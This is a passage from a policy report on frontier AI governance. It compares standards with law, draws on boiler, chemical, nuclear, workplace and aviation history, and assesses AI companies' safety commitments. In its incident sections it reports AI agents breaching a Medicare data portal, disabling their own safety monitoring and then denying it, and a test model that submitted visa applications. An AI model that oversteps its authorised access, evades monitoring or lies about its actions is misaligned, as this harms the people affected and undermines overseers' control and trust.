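| No definition of acceptable harm and risk | A scale for measuring the risk | The decision on how much to accept |
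| No statutory power to obtain models | Secure procedures for access | A duty to give access |
| No independent check of safety claims | Test methods, and criteria for competent testers | A duty to submit to the check |
| Too little control over training and internal use | Technical controls | A duty to use them before any customer is involved |
| No proof of safety required before release | The form and content of the evidence | A duty to provide it |
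| No compulsory incident reports | Definitions and a common form | A duty to report, with a deadline |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Criteria for using the power | The power itself |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stricter tests for open-weight models | Authority to forbid publication |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Evidence of what reasonable care requires | A right to compensation |
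| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Procedures for raising concerns inside a company | Protection against dismissal |

A standard could help close each of the ten but could not close any of them alone. Only the state can create a general duty, a right to compensation or a power to forbid.

The strongest objection to the list is that new powers could damage the voluntary cooperation that the Committee itself says made AISI's work possible. Companies may be less open with an institute that can punish them, and their lawyers may start to vet conversations between engineers that used to be informal. The government could reduce this risk by giving the powers to a separate regulator, but that regulator would need its own experts. The Committee does not think legislation aimed at known risks would be enough. It suggests Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm,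 a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

### Is it a false choice?

Even proposals for strict regulation often begin with standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, starts with a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST would draw it up within six months with national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. Each level would have its own safeguards, like the Centers for Disease Control's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Independent federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to facilities and models, and review the safeguards while the models were still in development. The proposal puts standards first on the grounds that regulators and examiners would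 otherwise have nothing to require or enforce.

A scale that the government writes and enforces is regulation, but its technical content would look much like an engineering standard. Six months is ambitious because evaluators are often unsure what a new model can do, whereas a laboratory generally knows which microbe it is handling. The penalties are also narrower than the rest of the plan, since liability for hiding serious risks appears under the heading of defence AI. The proposal gives examiners no explicit power to block a release.

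Wasi and colleagues start from standards and reach a similar combination. They want ISO-like protocols for AI but consider laws indispensable. They would have the law define acceptable behaviour and a technical standard define how a company shows that it complies. Their precedent is the GDPR, which required organisations to keep personal data secure but did not spell out every step. ISO 27001, a process standard for information security, gave organisations a practical method, with written policies, access controls and records that an auditor could check.

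They would extend this to AI with "nutrition labels", machine-readable files that accompany a model. A label would list at least two measures of bias, the model's energy use and the source of its training data. Regulators in Brussels and Washington could read the same file and apply different limits to it. The labels would help most with paperwork. None of the three core measurements would show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, so a label for a frontier model would need other entries.

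Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that ISO 27001 is an imperfect precedent. It covers how an organisation manages information, while an AI standard must also cover how a product behaves, and the same model may respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification. They find a closer parallel in the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, which spread after a US executive order and the government purchasing rules that followed. Wasi and colleagues describe this as adoption through procurement instead of law. The distinction is fairly weak, since the customer was the federal government and its suppliers could hardly refuse.

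Microsoft now accepts a version of the combined approach. It proposes requiring governments to test the most advanced models before release. Governments would build on industry's existing standards and practices but keep authority over the requirements.

*How Technical Safety Standards Could Promote TAI Safety* (O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, 2022) argues that voluntary standards can become law, because regulators often borrow from existing standards. ("TAI" is transformative AI, which changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.) On this view, engineers can do useful work on safety standards before any legislature is ready to act. But if developers write the early standards largely by themselves, a legislature that later makes those standards binding will also adopt the developers' judgment of how much risk is acceptable.

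## What happened in other industries that relied on standards, on law or on both?

Legislatures have been making engineers' standards legally binding for more than a century. Steam boilers were an early case, though the law came before the standard. The evidence on boilers is historical and fairly rough. Researchers have better data on chemical plants and ordinary workplaces, where they could compare pollution or injuries at similar sites under different arrangements.

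### Steam boilers

James Watt kept to low-pressure steam because he feared boilers would burst. High-pressure engines were lighter and cheaper, and American steamboat builders adopted them anyway. A federal report in 1848 listed about 230 steamboat explosions since 1816, with more than 2,500 deaths.

Software safety researcher Nancy Leveson compares this period with modern computing in "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software" (IEEE PSES *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Leveson writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Steam coming out of your subroutines?*, that people have invented very useful but dangerous technologies before, and that software engineers can learn from that history instead of repeating the mistakes. One parallel is that engine makers improved their engines much faster than anyone learned why boilers failed.

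The US government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers exploded. In the 1830s its members burst boilers on purpose, tested the strength of boiler iron and sent Congress a draft law with their results. Congress made little use of the draft and passed a weaker law in 1838, a few months after an explosion near Cincinnati killed well over 100 people. The law required boiler inspections every six months but did not specify what inspectors should test, and explosions continued.

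Owners and their allies in Congress resisted stricter rules as an attack on private property. The law of 1852 was much more specific. It set up a federal inspection service, required licences for engineers and pilots on passenger steamers, and capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors had to fill each boiler with cold water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. Historians generally credit the law with saving lives, but they cannot easily separate its effect from that of better boats or the spread of railways. It also did not prevent the worst disaster, in 1865, when the *Sultana*, certified to carry 376 people, took on more than 2,000 and exploded, killing over 1,100.

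Boilers on land remained mostly a private matter, with insurance companies doing many of the inspections. Then, in 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote its own boiler rules, and Ohio followed. Manufacturers now faced different requirements in different states, so ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, drew up a uniform code, published in 1915. States then began adopting the code as law.

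The comparison with AI is weakest on testing. The inspectors had a cheap test that exposed a weak boiler without hurting anyone. Evaluators of frontier models have no test as conclusive. The law of 1838 shows the risk of requiring inspections before anyone has specified the test.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried a standard that no one enforced. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

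Responsible Care was a process standard, with six codes and more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify an amount. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

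King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the researchers used these reports for 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to chemicals for which even a small spill had to be reported to the authorities, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility with others of its size and type.

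Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis, they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm.

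Their second method could estimate the programme's effect only from the few companies that joined or left during the period. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, avoided this limitation by using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Companies choose whether to join, and the ones that do may differ in ways that also affect their pollution. But a company joins with all its plants at once. In an example from their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the programme, which would then also cover a Dow plant in Louisiana that faced no such pressure. The researchers could therefore use the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict membership, and so estimate how membership affected pollution at a given plant.

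They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase equals about four years of progress. The method assumes that pressure on one plant does not change pollution at another. The estimate would be wrong if, for example, Dow had copied a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana.

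The same two researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated fall was only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates suggest that membership reduced accidents, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

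One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its own workers and gets into the news, whereas routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A voluntary programme that spreads good practice may work well against harms a company already wants to avoid. For an AI developer, these would include a model deleting a customer's files.

In 2002 the industry told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added outside verification for a security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The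 effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But their results are a reason not to expect much from certifying AI developers under ISO/IEC 42001, another process standard that lets each company set its own targets.

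### Nuclear power and its private inspectors

The American nuclear industry also set up a private body after an accident, but a federal regulator backed this one. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and can close them, kept its own inspectors.

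By around 2010, INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, though never from the company under inspection. INPO then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the heads of all 26 companies and read out every grade. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain it at the meeting.

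The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and it charged weaker sites higher premiums. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and it would probably have lost its cover.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how INPO and the NRC depended on each other. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters, held meetings and scheduled more inspections, but the owner's response remained inadequate. The plant shut down only when the NRC legally ordered it to in 1987, more than two years after INPO began reporting the problems. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an INPO panel condemned it so harshly that several executives lost their jobs.

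Under such an arrangement, the regulator may start to rely on the private body. GAO, Congress's investigative office, examined this risk in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). It found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work. About 12 times in two years, the NRC also chose not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. NRC notices are public and INPO's reports are not, so the companies learned of those problems but the public may not have. GAO told the NRC to publish its notices regardless.

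Secrecy may help INPO work, because plant managers can be frank with inspectors who will not publish what they hear. But it also makes INPO's results hard for outsiders to judge. A presentation at the think tank CSIS (2011) credits INPO and self-regulation with a large improvement since the 1980s. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from seven a year to none, and radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. These are the industry's own before-and-after figures. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

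The arrangement continues, and the two bodies jointly prepared *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. But the government's part in it is changing. A September letter to the NRC's chairman, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), says that the agency is revising 47 regulations and has "rebaselined" its oversight of reactors. The letter supports making regulation more efficient but questions whether the NRC has studied the combined effect on safety. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected to an earlier idea of replacing some NRC engineering inspections with companies' self-assessments, arguing that workers' biases can influence which samples they choose to check. If the NRC does become much weaker, that will test how well INPO works without a strong regulator.

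### Do government inspections work?

Researchers have come close to running an experiment on the regulation of ordinary workplaces, which they cannot do for the NRC's effect on nuclear power. The effect of inspections is hard to measure because regulators usually inspect the sites with the worst recent accidents, and injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some sites in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these sites with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. They counted injuries from insurance claims instead of company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

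Inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of their injury claims fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) estimated that one inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, counting indirect costs such as lost production. The researchers found no significant effect on jobs, wages, sales or survival. For sales, however, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

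The word "randomized" in the title is slightly too strong. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they picked the comparison companies themselves. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the evidence as moderate in a review.

A larger study of federal inspections avoids this problem, because a lottery decided which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces inspectors would visit. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that being inspected reduced serious injuries by 4% in the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, a result that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports 9% fewer serious injuries over five years. The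 earlier figure covered four years and did not adjust for the many workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, which probably explains part of the gap.

So government inspections very likely reduce injuries, perhaps by 4% to 9%. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit would help most.

All the companies in these studies were subject to the same safety law, whether or not they were inspected. The studies therefore measure what an inspection adds to the law, but not how much the law improves safety by making uninspected companies careful. They also cover familiar dangers, where an inspector knows what a safe machine looks like.

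Voluntary programmes are harder to evaluate. The federal agency runs one for workplaces with good safety records and reports that members' injury rates are far below average. Levine told Congress that this is weak evidence that the programme works, because a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. A voluntary AI safety programme that admitted only careful developers would also report good figures, even if membership didn't make them any safer.

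### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can miss a fatal design fault even when it has every legal power it needs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before any airline may carry passengers in it. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checks on its behalf.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal stabilizer about fourfold. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know how much the software's role had grown, and they let Boeing leave MCAS out of the manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short,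 because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if pilots needed simulator training.

Boeing paid the employees who checked its designs for the FAA. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that 39% of those who replied to a 2016 internal survey said they had felt undue pressure.

Delegation explains only part of what happened. After the first crash, the FAA itself calculated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came about three months after that calculation. The FAA then grounded the MAX, after China and the European Union had already done so.

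Flying was nevertheless extremely safe by then, and the FAA had delegated checks to manufacturers for decades. The MAX is better evidence against delegating work that the regulator no longer understands than against delegation in general. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint as checkers and made it an offence to pressure those checkers. The FAA also took back the final sign-off on each new MAX, and waited until September 2025 to return part of that work to Boeing.

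### How well do these conditions hold among AI developers?

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, lists what successful programmes have in common in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. They have an outside force that can discipline members, such as the threat of regulation, an impartial way of judging compliance, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The other cases suggest that a programme should also have few members and that an accident at one should hurt the others.

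| Condition | Where it held | Where it was weak | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checkers | Nuclear power: inspectors from INPO, from other companies and from the NRC | Aviation: Boeing staff checked Boeing's design | Partly: METR and AISI depend on companies' cooperation, and the EU Code requires outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Penalties | Nuclear power: closure by the NRC, and dearer insurance | Chemicals: the association never expelled anyone | Fines under the EU AI Act; AISI cannot impose any |
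| Shared exposure to accidents | Nuclear power | Chemicals: only a shared reputation | Uncertain |
| Few members | Nuclear power: 26 companies | Chemicals: about 1,500 companies, of which 160 had joined by 1996 | About a dozen leading developers, but anyone can run a model once its weights are public |

Shared exposure is the condition people most often assume will hold for AI. The nuclear companies supported INPO because they recognised that, in the words of the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, "all nuclear utilities are affected by the action of any one utility". But they also had little to gain from one another's failures, because most of their customers could not switch suppliers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

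Suppose a careless AI developer has a serious accident. Let q be the chance that governments respond by restricting every developer, which would cost each rival an amount L. Otherwise the rivals pick up the careless company's customers and each gain G. A rival is worse off from the accident only if:

q × L > (1 − q) × G

If L is 10 and G is 5, this holds when q is above one third. For the nuclear companies G was close to zero, so even a small chance of a general shutdown gave them a reason to help the weakest plant. An AI company that expects governments to punish only the company at fault has no such reason. A government could strengthen the incentive by making clear that a serious accident at one company would halt similar work at all of them, though this would be hard on careful developers.

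Even a high q may not be enough. The chemical companies shared a bad reputation, and King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public opinion instead of its members' behavior. AI companies could likewise respond to a frightening incident with advertising and lobbying.

INPO's methods would also be hard for AI developers to copy. INPO sends one company's engineers into another's plant, and an AI developer would be very unlikely to let a competitor's researchers study its training methods. Antitrust law often limits how far companies can jointly punish one of their peers. King and Lenox therefore suggest that "informed outsiders", independent of the industry but expert enough to judge it, should apply the penalties. A public agency could do this, and so could an insurer whose coverage developers needed.

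Outsiders also need data to judge whether a voluntary programme works. A law required every large chemical plant, whether or not it was in Responsible Care, to report its emissions in a comparable form. Without those reports, researchers could not have shown that the programme was failing to reduce pollution. King and Lenox doubt that anyone could have done such a study in most other industries. Frontier AI has no public record of that kind, so it would be hard to show that a voluntary programme worked well, even if it did.

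## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

There is no public record for AI companies like the chemical plants' emissions reports, so anyone checking whether they keep their safety promises has to rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish. Since 2023 the leading developers have made promises to two American presidents, to the governments at the Seoul summit and, in their own frameworks, to the public.

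Some companies have clearly broken their promises. Others rewrote a promise before it came due, which removes a protection people may have been counting on, though it isn't a breach. Many promises are so vague that nobody can tell whether a company has kept them. Companies have also sometimes kept promises when doing so was against their own interests.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to work towards sharing information about risks, study AI's effects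 on society, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change.

According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended these promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In the version that later companies signed, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the company's best existing one.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect employees who might steal its model weights. They scored each of the 16 companies on what it had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point only if they found evidence there. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the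 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The top six companies were all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. The first seven signatories also did better than those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' ordinary business already fitted the commitments more closely, so a high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what a company did.

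Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and many earned these points without doing anything. Up to about an eighth of all the points in the study may have been earned this way. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was still 84%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models.

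The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes average 17%.) The second-lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That result is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

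A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reports, the companies never promised to publish evidence, and describing how they guard their model weights could help a thief. Some companies mostly don't develop models, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them.

Other scores were probably too generous. Meta earned the point for "protecting children" through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never defined what protecting children meant. The 53% therefore measures what companies said they were doing, and could be too high or too low as a measure of promises kept.

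Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since nobody had the job of monitoring them. They suggest that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a promise, on what they did about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

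The clearest case of companies breaking a safety promise is their failure to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise was easy to check. When Zhang and colleagues wrote about it in November 2025, eight of the 20 companies had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

Twelve companies did publish frameworks. But *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three had therefore promised to do what they were already doing. The promise may have had more effect on companies such as Meta and xAI, which had no framework before Seoul, though they may also have been preparing for European rules that would require one.

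The promise to stop is much harder to test, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own safeguards. To prove that a company had broken this promise, an outsider would have to show that it released a model it knew to be over its own limit.

### Companies' own frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, such as how the company identifies risks and who is responsible for them. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. The median framework scored about 18%. A company that adopted every good practice already used by any of its peers would have scored 54%. The commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do in a given situation, or to check afterwards whether it had complied.

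Even so, companies have acted on their frameworks and internal standards when it was inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

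No law required OpenAI to give up that launch, so this is evidence that an internal standard can stop a release. But OpenAI was already under pressure over earlier incidents, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A short delay doesn't show what the company would do if a safe version were a year away and a rival were about to overtake it.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models' capabilities. In February 2026, it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports, one of which METR later reviewed.

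The argument has some merit, since a company that is careful alone can fall behind, as in the two-company race described earlier. But Anthropic already had rivals in 2023 and could have foreseen that a pause would let them get ahead. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so withdrawing it for that reason removes most of its value. Still, if a company thinks keeping its promise would do harm, saying so in advance is more honest than leaving the promise in place and breaking it later.

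The Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the change among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. All four had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. None has formally withdrawn that promise, but it means less if a company no longer explains in its own policy when it would stop.

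The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas of safety practice. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, but an independent panel of experts gives the grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

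These grades don't measure how well companies keep their promises. A company could keep every promise and still get a failing grade because it had promised very little. Anthropic ranked first in the same year that it dropped its best-known promise. The grades also combine test results with factors such as governance and transparency, and eWeek warns that they don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

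### OpenAI's published incidents

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, in June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach as a testing incident in which a model had reached beyond its test environment.

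It is hard to show that OpenAI broke a promise. It had never guaranteed that its agents would stay out of other people's computers. In 2023 it promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities. Its three months of silence fit badly with the spirit of that promise, but a company can work toward something indefinitely, and the White House set no deadline and named no government except the American one. The EU Code of Practice, by comparison, gives companies a fixed number of days to report certain serious incidents.

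On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

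*The New York Times* found that OpenAI's managers had dismissed internal security warnings months before OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that emails seen by the newspaper show executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI and the other 2023 signatories had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues had already decided not to give OpenAI the point for that promise, because they found too little evidence that its team had the resources or authority to act.

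Publishing the incidents still counts in OpenAI's favour. A company that looks for such cases and reports them will appear worse than one that doesn't look, so counting published incidents is a poor way to compare developers. It may also discourage them from publishing.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The newspaper's report appeared on 29 September 2026, the day Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of control the companies agreed to. The first dates came later, after a meeting with Trump's AI task force on 3 December.

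| Layer | What the companies agreed to | First dates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
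| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive the auditors' reports and ensure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them regardless.

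The White House did not announce any way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misuse AI. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, described the accord as a start. But David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the solution, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

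Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the agreement as a path to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Londoño calls it "in many ways a positive step" but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, rejected the approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race would reduce the danger, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions.

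The history of self-regulation in other industries so far supports Pascal's side of this argument. The accord provides for auditors and regular meetings, but it has little of the outside discipline that Andrew King found in successful programmes. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributes this first action to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Yet the task force has no statutory authority, as *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes. It can embarrass a company or ask an agency with legal powers to act.

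The accord is nevertheless easier to check than the 2023 commitments were, because it should be clear by January whether each company has hired an auditor. The promises about the controls are looser. The companies committed to "minimum internal standards" (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026), but there is no published minimum that an outsider could hold them to. They only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January.

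The auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They will report their findings to a committee of the company's own board. If they find that the controls don't work, the directors are supposed to make sure that managers fix them, but nobody outside the company can use the accord to force the company to do so.

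## Why do AI companies resist regulation, and when do they ask for it?

The six companies that signed the White House accord accepted that its measures might eventually become law. Some of them had spent the previous two years fighting particular bills, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory rules. A company's support for a law seems to depend on who would enforce it, which developers it would cover and what the penalties would be.

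### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would have had to test these models and take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill would also have made developers liable for some harms, protected whistleblowers and set up a state Board of Frontier Models.

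OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. xAI supported it, and so did Anthropic after some amendments, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". More than 130 startup founders and the startup investor Y Combinator wrote that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters (2024), a Californian news site. The site also reported that the large companies said much less about the whistleblower protections.

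That August, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, that it supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely but wanted the federal government to pursue it. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks but didn't name a test or safeguard that it thought unreasonable.

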